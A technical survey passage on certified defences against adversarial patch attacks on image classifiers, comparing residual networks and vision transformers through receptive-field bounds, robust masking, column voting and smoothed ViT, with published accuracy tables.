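# Certified robustness for vision transformers and residual networks

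## What a patch certificate promises and why the architecture matters

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of the picture, usually a square, whose pixels an attacker can set to any values to make the label wrong. An attacker can also print the patch and stick it to a physical object, so that every photograph of the object includes it. Eykholt and colleagues made a traffic-sign classifier mislabel a stop sign by putting small stickers on it.

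Undefended networks have very little resistance to patch attacks. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50, a standard network for photographs, on 5,000 images from ImageNet, a benchmark collection with 1,000 classes. Their patch covered 3% of the pixels and they tried only five random positions per image, yet the network mislabelled 99.9% of the attacked images. Some early defences erased or smoothed suspicious regions, but they were weak against attackers who designed their patches with the defence in mind. A certified defence instead provides a proof that, on a given image, no change within a stated limit can make the answer wrong.

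### What the attacker may do

The proof needs an exact description of the allowed changes, which the field calls a threat model. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, give the usual one for patches. Let x be the clean image and ℛ the set of regions where a patch may sit. A grid b of zeros and ones, the same size as the image, describes each region: 0 inside the patch, 1 outside. The attacker picks any b from ℛ and any image z, and submits

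x′ = b ⊙ x + (1 − b) ⊙ z

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the picture stays as it was. Inside, every pixel takes whatever value the attacker likes. The threat model, written A(x), is the set of all images x′ that the attacker can make from x in this way.

The example throughout is a single square patch of 32 by 32 pixels, placed anywhere on an image of 224 by 224. It covers 1,024 of 50,176 pixels, or about 2%. The square has 193 possible positions along each axis, so ℛ contains 37,249 regions. For each region the attacker chooses 3,072 colour values (three per pixel). With 256 levels per value, that makes roughly 10 to the power 7,398 possible patches per region, which is too many to test them all.

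The attacker is also assumed to know the network's weights, the defence algorithm and its settings. This assumption is deliberately harsh, so that the proof still holds if these details leak.

Because the attacker may leave some pixels inside the square unchanged, the threat model covers every smaller patch and any round or ragged sticker that fits within the square. It does not cover a 40-pixel square or two stickers in opposite corners. The defender therefore has to choose a maximum patch size in advance. A larger ℛ can include other shapes or several patches, but the defender then has more to prove.

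### The certificate and the accuracy figures

Write D for the defended model, meaning the network together with whatever procedure the defence adds, and y for the correct label. A certificate for the image x is a proof that

D(x′) = D(x) = y for every x′ in A(x).

*PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes D from the certification procedure, a second program that takes a clean image, its correct label and the threat model, and returns true only if the statement above holds. D runs on every image in deployment, attacked or not. The certification procedure runs on a labelled test set because it needs the label to check that the protected answer is correct.

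Such a test gives two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that D labels correctly. Certified robust accuracy is the share for which the certification procedure returns true. *PatchCleanser* reports a headline result of 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified robust accuracy on ImageNet, for a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Out of every 1,000 test images, D labels 839 correctly, and 621 of those are certified. D might mislabel the other 218 under attack.

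That uncertainty about the 218 is why certified robust accuracy is a lower bound. When the certification procedure returns true, no attack within the threat model can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A false result means only that the procedure failed to find a proof, and a successful patch may not exist. Accuracy measured under real attacks is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. The true worst-case accuracy lies between these two bounds. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, because A(x) includes the unaltered image, so a defence that reduces clean accuracy also lowers the limit on its robust accuracy.

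Certified robust accuracy is measured on a test set and estimates how the defence would perform on similar images. An image in deployment has no label and may already contain a patch, so the operator cannot repeat the test procedure on it. Xiang and colleagues state in *PatchCleanser* that they do not aim to provide guarantees for individual images in the wild.

### How information spreads through the two kinds of network

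Whether a proof is possible depends on how far a patch's effect can spread through the network.

A residual network, or ResNet, is a deep stack of convolutions. A convolution computes a grid of features, each a vector of numbers. It computes each feature from a small block of neighbouring cells in the grid below, called the kernel and typically 3 by 3. The stride is the distance between neighbouring blocks, and a stride of 2 halves the grid's width and height. Skip connections add the input of a group of layers to its output, which makes very deep stacks trainable. ResNet-50 has 50 layers and turns a 224-pixel image into a final grid of 7 by 7 features. It averages those 49 features and computes one score per class from the average. Information spreads only a step or two per layer, but it can travel far because the network has many layers and each halving of the grid doubles the distance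 one step covers.

The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and maps each square to a vector, called a token. A 224-pixel image gives 14 by 14, or 196, tokens. The network adds a position code to each token and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front. The base model then applies 12 layers, each with a self-attention step that mixes the tokens and a small network that processes every token separately, with skip connections around both. The final state of the class token determines the label.

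In self-attention every token i receives a weighted sum of contributions v from all tokens j:

output of i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d).

The vectors q, k and v are linear functions of the tokens, and d is a scaling constant. An exponential is always positive, so every weight aᵢⱼ is positive, no matter how far apart the two squares are in the image.

### Counting the features a patch can reach

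The receptive field of a feature is the part of the input image that can influence it. In a convolutional network, its size depends only on the layer settings. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives this size by adding up each layer's kernel size minus one, multiplied by the product of all earlier layers' strides, and then adding one. If skip connections create several aligned routes from input to output, the longest one determines the size. *Size Matters* (2021) therefore leaves residual connections out of its calculation, because it uses only the spatial upper bound.

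For ResNet-50 the sum runs as follows. Kernels of size 1 add nothing and do not appear.

| Layers | Kernel size | Image pixels per grid step | Pixels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Pooling layer | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Stage 1, three convolutions | 3 | 4 | 24 |
| Stage 2, four convolutions | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| Stage 3, six convolutions | 3 | 16 | 192 |
| Stage 4, three convolutions | 3 | 32 | 192 |

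The sum is 482, and adding one gives 483 pixels, the value that Araujo and colleagues list. The figure varies a little between implementations. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) reports 427 for the version in torchvision, a widely used software library. In that version, the first 3 by 3 convolution of stages 2, 3 and 4 halves the resolution itself, so it still works on the finer grid. This removes 8, 16 and 32 pixels from the sum.

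Suppose now that neighbouring features have receptive fields r pixels wide whose starting points lie s pixels apart, and that the patch is p pixels wide. Along one axis, feature i depends on the pixels from is to is + r − 1. A patch that covers the pixels from a to a + p − 1 touches this stretch exactly when is lies between a − r + 1 and a + p − 1. That range contains p + r − 1 whole numbers, and the number of multiples of s among them is at most

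⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Xiang and colleagues reach the same bound in *PatchGuard* from the opposite end, by asking how wide a patch can grow before it touches one more field. Features outside this window keep exactly the values they had on the clean image, whatever the attacker prints.

Take a network with a receptive field of r = 17 pixels and a stride of s = 8. A 32-pixel patch can corrupt at most (32 + 17 − 1) / 8 = 6 features per axis, or a 6 by 6 block. The field fits in 26 positions along each side of the image, so the final grid has 676 features and the patch can reach at most 36 of them, about 5%. The patch cannot affect the other 95%, so a defence can rely on them. Widening the field to 33 pixels raises the bound to 8 features per axis, which is still a small part of the grid.

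For ResNet-50, with r = 483 and s = 32, the formula gives 17 features per axis, on a grid that has 7. The positions of the fields show that one patch reaches every feature, which the bound alone does not. According to the formula of Araujo and colleagues, the leftmost feature depends on pixels −239 to 243 and the rightmost on pixels −47 to 435. The image runs from 0 to 223, and positions outside that range are padding. Each of the 49 features therefore has a field that covers the whole image, so the attacker may corrupt all of them from any position. In the 427-pixel version, the first row and column of features miss a 10-pixel strip at the far edge, but a 32-pixel patch is too wide to fit inside that strip, so it still reaches every feature.

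A vision transformer reaches this point much sooner. Before the first attention step, each token depends only on its own square of the image, so r and s are both 16. The patch then alters at most 3 tokens per axis, or 9 of the 196 in total, and only 4 if it lines up with the grid. After one attention step, all 196 tokens and the class token depend on those 9, so the formula no longer limits how many tokens the patch can affect. The other 11 layers don't change this.

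### Why only the theoretical field counts in a proof

A feature in a deep network may hardly depend on some of the distant pixels in its theoretical receptive field. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measures how strongly a feature reacts to a small change in each pixel, averaged over many inputs, and calls the area with a non-negligible reaction the effective receptive field. In the networks it analyses, the strength of the reaction follows roughly a bell curve across the field, because central pixels have many more routes to the feature than pixels at the rim. With n layers, the theoretical field widens in proportion to n, but the effective field widens only in proportion to √n. One ResNet trained in the study to label street scenes had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide and an effective field about 100 pixels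 wide before training and 150 after.

Later measurements mostly agree that influence is concentrated. Kim and colleagues fitted the bell curve to the torchvision ResNets and found a standard deviation of about 64 pixels for ResNet-50 and 60 for ResNet-152, although the deeper network's theoretical receptive field is more than three times as wide. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that a final token in a vision transformer reacts mainly to its own square of the image and only slightly to the rest. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021), however, reports that even the lowest layers combined short-range attention with attention across the whole image, and that all attention in the highest layers was long-range.

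Replacing r with the effective width in the formula would make the certificate invalid for any network. The proof requires features outside the window to keep exactly their clean values, and a small effective field does not guarantee that. Luo and colleagues drew the field's edge where the influence falls below about 5% of the central value, so pixels beyond it still have some influence. Their measurement averages over ordinary photographs and covers only tiny changes, while the certificate has to hold for patches that look like no photograph and for an attacker who may turn a black pixel white. A unit that is off on the clean image shows no response to small changes, but a patch can still switch it on. For ResNet-50 the replacement would also gain little, since two standard deviations on either side of the centre already span about 250 pixels, more than the image is wide.

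*PatchGuard* formally defines a feature's receptive field by counting the pixels for which the feature's gradient is non-zero. If the gradient is evaluated on a single image, this count could leave out pixels that matter under attack. The window size therefore has to be calculated from the kernels and strides, which limit the pixels that can affect a feature for every possible input.

The attack on ResNet-50 shows that the effective field offers little protection. Xiang and colleagues also derived a separate label from each final feature, and found that 59.9% of these local labels were wrong on clean images and 84.4% on attacked ones. The high error rate on clean images is unsurprising, because the network never had to classify from a single feature. The patch raised the share of wrong local labels by only about 25 points, yet the network still failed almost every time. They attribute this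 to the averaging step, in which a few features with extremely large values outweigh all the others. Concentrated influence may explain why many local labels survived, but it did not protect the final answer.

### Restrict, wrap or bound

Certifying an ordinary residual network or vision transformer is difficult because one small patch can reach every final feature. One approach is to restrict the network so that a patch reaches only a small number of features, then combine the features so that a corrupted minority cannot decide the outcome. This takes roughly one pass through the network per image, but each feature is computed from less of the image. *PATCHCURE* notes that *PatchGuard* reached 54.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-50 or base-size vision transformer can exceed 80%.

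A wrapper leaves the network unchanged. It runs the network on copies of the image with different parts hidden, so that at least some copies don't show the patch, and compares the answers. Accuracy on unattacked images falls very little, by about one percentage point in the best case that *PATCHCURE* cites. However, many defences that query the network repeatedly need 10 to 100 times as much computation as the undefended model.

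The remaining method assumes that every feature may change and calculates by how much, layer by layer, to determine whether the class scores can change order. Chiang and colleagues used this method to obtain the first certificates against patches. Xiang and colleagues report in *PatchCleanser* that the method's training required so much computation that the method applied only to small networks and low-resolution images. The wrapper is the natural starting point for a full-size network that its owner cannot retrain. Restriction has the simplest proof, because most of it follows from the corrupted-feature formula.

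## Restricting what a convolutional network sees

The corrupted-feature formula holds for any convolutional network, but it helps only when the receptive field is small. Certifying a ResNet this way requires shrinking its kernels and strides, retraining it, and replacing the final average with a rule that a few corrupted features cannot dominate. An alternative keeps the ResNet's layers almost unchanged and shows the network one narrow strip of the image at a time. These methods date from 2019 to 2021. Later defences achieve better results on ImageNet, but several reuse the same components.

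### From ResNet-50 to BagNet

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a restricted version of ResNet-50. BagNet was designed to make the network's decisions easier to explain, not for security. It classifies an image by which small local features occur in it, regardless of their position. It replaces many of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 kernels with 1 by 1 kernels, which do not enlarge the receptive field. It also reduces the strides of certain convolution and pooling layers to 1, as Xiang and colleagues describe in *PATCHCURE*.

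Restricting the receptive field requires both smaller kernels and smaller strides. A single 3 by 3 kernel on ResNet-50's last grid adds 64 pixels to the receptive field, while all the layers of a network with a 17-pixel receptive field can add only 16 pixels in total.

Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, give a block-by-block plan for a similar network with one initial convolution and eight residual blocks:

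| Layers | Kernel size | Image pixels per grid step | Pixels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Block 1 (stride 2) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Block 3 (stride 2) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Block 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Blocks 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8 | 1 | 2 or 4 | 0 |

The sum is 16, so the receptive field is 17 pixels wide. A 3 by 3 kernel in block 7 would widen it by another 8 pixels, to 25.

Smaller strides leave the network with a larger grid. BagNet-17, with a 17-pixel field and a stride of 8, has a final grid of 26 by 26 features, compared to 7 by 7 for ResNet-50, so its last layers process about 14 times as many positions. A 1 by 1 kernel needs a ninth of the multiplications of a 3 by 3 kernel, which offsets part of the extra work. In *PATCHCURE*, BagNet-17 processed 192 images per second and ResNet-50 about 296, making BagNet-17 roughly 1.5 times slower. An earlier timing in *PatchGuard*,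 on different hardware, showed almost no difference (12.1 and 11.8 milliseconds per image).

### Limiting what each location can contribute

A 32-pixel patch can affect at most 36 of BagNet-17's 676 features. BagNet still provides no certificate on its own, because its final average does not limit how much each feature contributes.

The last layer, which turns the averaged feature into class scores, is linear, so applying it to every feature and then averaging gives the same result. Each location can therefore have its own score for every class. If a patch raises one location's score for a wrong class by 10,000, the average for that class rises by almost 15, which may be enough to outweigh the evidence from the rest of the image.

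Clipped BagNet, by Zhang and colleagues, directly limits each local score u by passing it through tanh(0.05u − 1), which lies between −1 and 1. At each corrupted location, an attacker can at most push the correct class to −1 and a rival to 1, so k corrupted locations give the rival a lead of at most 2k. The defence therefore certifies the image if the correct class's total lead across the unaffected locations is more than 2k. For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, the lead must be more than 72.

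Clipping also weakens evidence for the correct class. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang and colleagues limited BagNet-17's local scores to between 0 and 50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and clean accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.7%. A range of 0 to 5 reduced it to 87.9%, while ResNet-50 lost less than one percentage point under the same limit. They argue that when each location sees so little of the image, only a few recognise the object, and these need high scores to outweigh the others.

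### Removing the most suspicious window

PatchGuard avoids an upper limit on the scores. Its procedure, called robust masking, handles each class separately:

1. Take the local scores for the class and set negative ones to zero. Otherwise an attacker could use large negative scores to pull down the correct class.
2. Slide a window over the grid and find the position with the highest total. The window is as large as the largest block that a patch can corrupt, which is 6 by 6 for BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch.
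3. Remove that window and add up the remaining scores.

The prediction is the class with the highest total after masking. The mask removes very high scores that a patch creates for a wrong class, and scores low enough to escape the mask add little to that class's total.

The proof makes this argument exact. Removing the window with the highest total leaves the smallest possible remainder. Writing u for the local scores after step 1, the final score of class c is

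S(c) = the minimum, over all windows v, of the sum of u(c) outside v.

Suppose the patch corrupts the features in window w. For a wrong class, w is one of the windows in the minimum, so S(c) cannot exceed the sum of the clean scores outside w. This holds for anything the attacker puts inside w. For the correct class y, S(y) can only fall if local scores fall, so the attacker can do no worse than set all of y's scores inside w to zero. The mask then removes a second window, which contains genuine evidence. The image is certified if, for every possible w and every wrong class c,

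the minimum, over all v, of the sum of u(y) outside both w and v

is greater than

the sum of u(c) outside w.

Xiang and colleagues prove the same bounds by considering four cases: the mask covers the corrupted window exactly, misses it, overlaps part of it, or is absent. The last case arises only if the defender sets a threshold below which the procedure masks nothing. On ImageNette with a 2% patch, masking every image reduced clean accuracy from 95.5% to 95.0% and gave 86.7% certified robust accuracy. Higher thresholds steadily reduced certified accuracy, so Xiang and colleagues recommend masking every image.

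The test is strict because the correct class loses up to 72 locations while its rival loses only 36. It can still succeed because most predictions don't depend on any single window. BagNet-17 misclassified 4.1% of ImageNette images with nothing removed, and 7.3% of the images had at least one 6 by 6 window whose removal led to a wrong answer.

The certification procedure runs the network only once, then compares sums on the 26 by 26 grid for 441 window positions. In deployment, robust masking increased BagNet-17's time per image from 12.1 to 16.6 milliseconds.

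Training has a large effect on certified robust accuracy. Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet for a further 20 rounds while masking the window with the most evidence for the correct class, which forced the network to use evidence from other windows. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, certified robust accuracy rose from 13.3% to 26.0%, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

The defender has to choose the window size in advance, but choosing one that is too large lowers certified robust accuracy only slightly. When Xiang and colleagues used a window meant for a 4.5% patch against a 1% patch on ImageNette, certified robust accuracy was 86.0%, compared to 89.0% with the matching window.

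### Counting votes from strips of the image

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced de-randomised smoothing, which uses an ordinary ResNet. For every position of a vertical band b pixels wide, the defence makes a copy of the image, called an ablation, with everything outside the band hidden. The network classifies each ablation, and the class with the most votes is the answer.

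Levine and Feizi change the network only by adding three input channels, which distinguish a hidden pixel from every real colour, and they train it on ablated images. The defence's name refers to an earlier method that kept randomly chosen pixels. That method had far too many possible selections to try them all, so it could only estimate the vote from samples. A band has only as many positions as the image has columns, so the newer defence can count every vote exactly.

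A patch p pixels wide can affect only the bands that overlap it. The corrupted-feature formula, with a receptive field of b and a stride of 1, puts their number at

p + b − 1.

A band that reaches the right edge continues at the left edge, so an image 224 pixels wide always gives 224 bands.

Each exposed band can at worst switch from the winner to the runner-up. The winner then loses one vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by 2. The answer is safe against every patch if the lead over every other class is greater than

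2(p + b − 1).

With a band 19 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch can affect 50 of the 224 votes, so the winner needs a lead of more than 100. If the votes split between only two classes, the winner needs at least 163 of them, or 73%. If the other votes are scattered, fewer are enough. For example, a class with 120 votes passes if no rival has more than 19. A lead of exactly 100 is also enough if the winner comes before its rival in the fixed label order used to settle ties.

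The proof does not depend on the network's internal structure. The ResNet can have any depth, and every feature inside it may depend on the whole band, because only the input is restricted. A 19-pixel band contains 8.5% of the image.

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used images 299 pixels wide, bands 25 pixels wide and a square patch 42 pixels wide, which covers about 2% of the image. The patch exposed 66 votes, so certification needed a lead of about 132 votes out of 299. They reported 44.6% clean accuracy and 13.9% certified robust accuracy on 1,000 test images. They also let a band vote for every class whose score passed a threshold, or for none if no score did. The certification condition still holds, because an exposed band can change each class's count by at most one.

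A 25 by 299 band contains far more pixels than BagNet-17's 17 by 17 field, yet the defended model that uses these bands is less accurate on clean images than PatchGuard, possibly because the network has to classify each band separately and the votes are counted without regard to its confidence. BagNet adds up its local scores during training, so weak clues from many locations can combine.

The method is also computationally intensive because it runs the network separately on every band. In *PATCHCURE* it processed 1.5 images per second, about 200 times fewer than an undefended ResNet-50. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) notes that vision transformers later made the same kind of voting more robust and reduced its computation.

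Vertical bands also offer little protection against low, wide patches, because the number of exposed votes depends only on the patch's width. For the same reason, the certificate for a 32-pixel patch also covers a strip 32 pixels wide that runs the full height of the image. Metzen and Yatsura tested patches with an area of 24 pixels on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Patches of 24 by 1 and 12 by 2 pixels reduced the certified robust accuracy of column voting to nearly zero. With the 4-pixel bands that Levine and Feizi found best, a patch 24 pixels wide exposes 27 of the 32 votes. Certification would then need a lead of about 54 votes, which is impossible with only 32.

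Square blocks avoid this dependence on width. A patch overlaps at most (p + b − 1)² blocks of side b. However, a 224-pixel image has 50,176 block positions, so blocks would need 224 times as many passes as bands. Levine and Feizi also found that bands certified more images than blocks when the patch was square. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) objects more broadly that both versions assume a patch size and placement that real disturbances may not match. Its example is medical imaging, where artefacts can be irregular or spread over several regions.

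### Training the network for its certificate

BagCert, by Metzen and Yatsura, collects votes from small regions in a single pass. It uses the restricted ResNet in the first table, whose final grid has 56 by 56 locations. For each class, every location votes 1 if its score is at least zero and 0 otherwise, so a corrupted location has no more influence than any other. With a 17-pixel receptive field and a stride of 4, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most 12 by 12 locations, or 144 of 3,136.

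Under Levine and Feizi's condition, certification would need a total lead of more than 288. That is stricter than necessary, because it assumes that all exposed locations currently support the correct class. For every patch position, BagCert instead counts only the votes outside the exposed block. The correct class must lead among those votes by more than the number of exposed locations, since at worst all the exposed locations vote against it.

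A small example in *PatchGuard* shows the difference. Eleven votes stand in a row, C for correct and W for wrong:

C C W C C W C C W C C

The patch can change any three neighbouring votes. The correct class leads by 8 to 3, which is one vote short of the lead of 6 that the first condition requires. But any three neighbours include one vote that is already wrong, so the patch can flip only two correct votes, and the correct class still wins 6 to 5. On ImageNet, the same BagCert network reached 18.9% certified robust accuracy with Levine and Feizi's condition and 22.9% with the position-by-position check.

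Metzen and Yatsura also train the network directly for a large lead. Let m be the smallest lead of the correct class over any other class, divided by the number of locations. Training minimises

−min(m, M)

where M is a chosen target. Once the lead on an image reaches the target, increasing it further brings no reward. For ImageNet they set M to 0.25, which corresponds to a lead of 784 votes.

Ordinary training adjusts weights according to how the output responds to tiny changes in them, but a vote of 0 or 1 doesn't change until its score crosses zero. BagCert therefore computes the answer from the hard votes but calculates the weight adjustments as if each vote followed a smooth S-shaped curve. On ImageNet, training also tended to stall with nearly identical votes at every location, so BagCert adds a term that rewards the network for concentrating its votes on one class.

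Running certification on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the trained network took about seven minutes. On CIFAR-10, the network had at least 40% certified robust accuracy for every shape of 24-pixel patch, including those for which column voting failed.

### Where the accuracy goes

Xiang and colleagues list the historical ImageNet results in *PATCHCURE*, for one square patch that covers 2% of the image:

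| Model | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 0% | 295.5 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 181.5 |
| De-randomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |

BagCert's figure here is slightly lower than the 22.9% in its own paper. PatchGuard had the best result, but it certified fewer than half of the images it classified correctly.

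Most of the lost clean accuracy comes from the restricted architecture. *PATCHCURE* reports clean accuracies of 74.7%, 73.0% and 67.3% for undefended BagNets with receptive fields of 45, 33 and 17 pixels. ResNet-50 reaches 80.1%, so the restriction alone lowers accuracy by 5.4 to 12.8 points.

In *PatchGuard*'s own measurements, ResNet-50 reached 76.1%, undefended BagNet-17 reached 56.5%, and BagNet-17 with robust masking reached 54.6%. The architecture therefore accounts for 19.6 of the 21.5 points lost, and masking for only 1.9. *PATCHCURE* also found a loss of 1.9 points when it combined its newer BagNet-17 with a different masking rule. The 12.7-point gap between *PatchGuard*'s 54.6% and the 67.3% for *PATCHCURE*'s undefended BagNet-17 overstates the effect of masking, because *PATCHCURE* trained its networks with a newer and better recipe.

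How a defence combines the local evidence affects certified robust accuracy much more. Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard both build on BagNet, but Clipped BagNet's certified robust accuracy was 7.1% and PatchGuard's was 26.0%. Without its special training, PatchGuard reached 13.3%, so the training accounted for about two thirds of the difference.

A wider receptive field recovers clean accuracy but doesn't necessarily certify more images, because the patch also reaches more features. With robust masking on ImageNette and a 2% patch, Xiang and colleagues found:

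| Receptive field | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| 17 pixels | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| 33 pixels | 96.3% | 86.0% |

These figures are far better than those for the full ImageNet, so the accuracy lost through restriction depends heavily on the task. On cat and dog photographs, PatchGuard's clean accuracy was only 0.9 points below ResNet-50's, and it certified 91.4% of the images. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, even though it also has only ten classes. The undefended BagNet reached 85.4% there, and ResNet-50 reached 97.0%. Xiang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the low resolution, because a small region of a 32-pixel image often contains too little detail to recognise anything. A restricted network is therefore most practical for high-resolution images and a few classes that differ in small details.

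## Restricting what a vision transformer sees

Column voting restricts only the input, so a vision transformer can replace the ResNet even though its attention is global. Tokens within a band can all attend to one another, and the condition on the vote lead stays the same.

For a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, PatchGuard certified 26.0% of the images, while column voting with a base-size vision transformer certifies 38.3%. Better training has since raised the transformer's figure to between 40% and 45%. Column voting requires fine-tuning the network on narrow bands, so it cannot defend a model that nobody can retrain.

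### Hidden pixels in the two kinds of network

A ResNet processes a hidden area like any other part of the picture. Its kernels compute features from blank pixels, and along the edges of the visible band they mix blank pixels with real ones. The band also covers fewer grid steps as the grid gets coarser. A 19-pixel band is about five steps wide after ResNet-50's first stage, where a step spans 4 pixels, but less than one step wide in the last stage, where a step spans 32. The network then averages 49 features that all depend mostly on blank pixels.

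A vision transformer cuts the image into squares before any information mixes between them. If a square is completely hidden, the network can leave out its token, because attention works on any number of tokens. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, which record where the visible band lies. They can also exchange information across the full height of the band in the first layer, while a ResNet needs many layers to connect the top with the bottom.

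Salman, Jain and colleagues gave these reasons for expecting transformers to classify bands more accurately in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021). However, when they kept the hidden tokens as blank squares, accuracy on the bands barely changed. Dropping tokens therefore saves computation but does not explain the higher accuracy. Perhaps attention learns to give blank squares little weight, which a fixed kernel cannot do. Li, Zhang and Xie, in *ViP* (2022), consider the reason for the transformers' advantage still unclear.

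### Smoothed ViT

The defence of Salman and colleagues, called smoothed ViT, classifies an image in five steps:

1. For each position of the band, copy the image and set every pixel outside the band to zero.
2. Convert the copy into tokens and add their position codes.
3. Drop every token whose square is completely hidden.
4. Run the attention layers on the remaining tokens and the class token, and count the predicted class as one vote.
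5. Return the class with the most votes.

Levine and Feizi had used extra input channels to distinguish hidden pixels from black ones. Salman and colleagues found this unnecessary, reproducing the earlier results with hidden pixels simply set to zero. They trained public pre-trained networks for 30 more epochs on ImageNet, showing them only a randomly placed 19-pixel band of each image. Training took a few hours for the smallest models and about two days for the largest ResNet on one V100 graphics processor.

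A 19-pixel band usually touches 2 of the 14 token columns, and never more than 3. With 3 columns the network processes 42 of the 196 tokens, or 21%. Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so the number of pairs falls from 196² = 38,416 to 42² = 1,764, under 5% of the original number.

The overall saving is smaller than that, because a transformer spends most of its computation on layers that process each token separately. For N tokens of d numbers each, Salman and colleagues give the cost as proportional to

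N²d + Nd²

where the first term stands for attention and the second for the layers that process tokens one by one. The base model has d = 768. The second term is then larger even with all 196 tokens, and the cost of a band falls roughly in line with the number of tokens.

Averaged over all positions, a 19-pixel band needs about 30 tokens, or 15% of the full set, so 224 bands should take about as much computation as 34 ordinary passes. In measurements, an undefended base model took 0.95 seconds for 1,024 images, and the same model with 224 votes per image took 31.5 seconds, or 33 times as long. ResNet-50 has no tokens to drop, and its time rose from 0.67 to 149.5 seconds, a factor of 223.

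### Using fewer bands

Neighbouring bands show almost the same pixels, so the defence can also skip most of them. With a stride of 10, it uses only the bands that start at pixels 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 220, which makes 23 votes. The corrupted-feature formula, with the band width as the receptive field, limits the exposed votes to

⌈(32 + 19 − 1) / 10⌉ = 5.

The winning class then needs a lead of more than 10 out of 23 votes, almost the same proportion as more than 100 out of 224, so certified robust accuracy fell only slightly, from 38.3% to 36.9% for the base model. Its clean accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.3%. The time to process 1,024 images dropped to 3.2 seconds, about five times that of an undefended ResNet-50.

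Anyone who implements this should directly count the bands that the patch can touch, because the formula in the appendix of Salman and colleagues includes the patch width and the stride but omits the band width. The formula gives 5 for both 19-pixel and 37-pixel bands. That happens to be correct for 19-pixel bands, but the patch can touch 7 of the 37-pixel bands. The published accuracies fit the correct count, since certified accuracy at stride 10 is identical for patches of 1% and 2%, and both sizes can touch 5 bands.

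If a band that reaches the right edge of the image continues on the left, the bands starting at pixels 220 and 0 are only 4 pixels apart. A patch in the leftmost 32 columns then touches 6 bands, which start at 210, 220, 0, 10, 20 and 30, so the winner needs a lead of more than 12. A stride that divides 224 avoids the uneven gap. With a stride of 8, for example, there are 28 bands and a patch touches at most 7.

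### Transformers against residual networks

To isolate the effect of the architecture, Salman and colleagues ran the same voting scheme with residual networks and transformers of similar size. All the models below used 19-pixel bands at every position, and the patch covered 2% of the image. Parameter counts are in millions.

| Base classifier | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
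|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 50.6% | 19.8% | 39.8 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5 | 52.3% | 22.9% | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-Small | 22 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-Base | 86 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |

The transformer was more accurate and faster in every pair. On CIFAR-10, with a 4-by-4-pixel patch, the pattern was similar but the gaps were smaller. ResNet-50 certified 59.0% of the images and ViT-Small 63.8%.

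Part of the gap on ImageNet comes from the band width used in training. A width of 19 pixels suits transformers better than ResNets. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 on 37-pixel bands, its certified robust accuracy rose from 18% to 27%, while ViT-Small gained only 1.3 points from wider bands. With the best width for each, the transformer's advantage shrinks from about 13 points to 6. The pre-trained ViT-Small also started with clean accuracy 3.6 points higher than ResNet-50's, before any defence was added.

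An independent comparison gives a less uniform picture. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, trained several base classifiers for 120 rounds and let a band vote for every class whose score exceeded 0.2. Certified robust accuracy for 19-pixel bands and a 2% patch came out as follows in the two studies:

| Base classifier | Salman and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
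|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.3% | 23.5% |
| ViT-Small | 31.6% | 27.8% |
| Large convolutional network | 28.1% (Wide ResNet-101-2) | 35.0% (ResNeXt-101) |
| ViT-Base | 38.3% | 28.7% |

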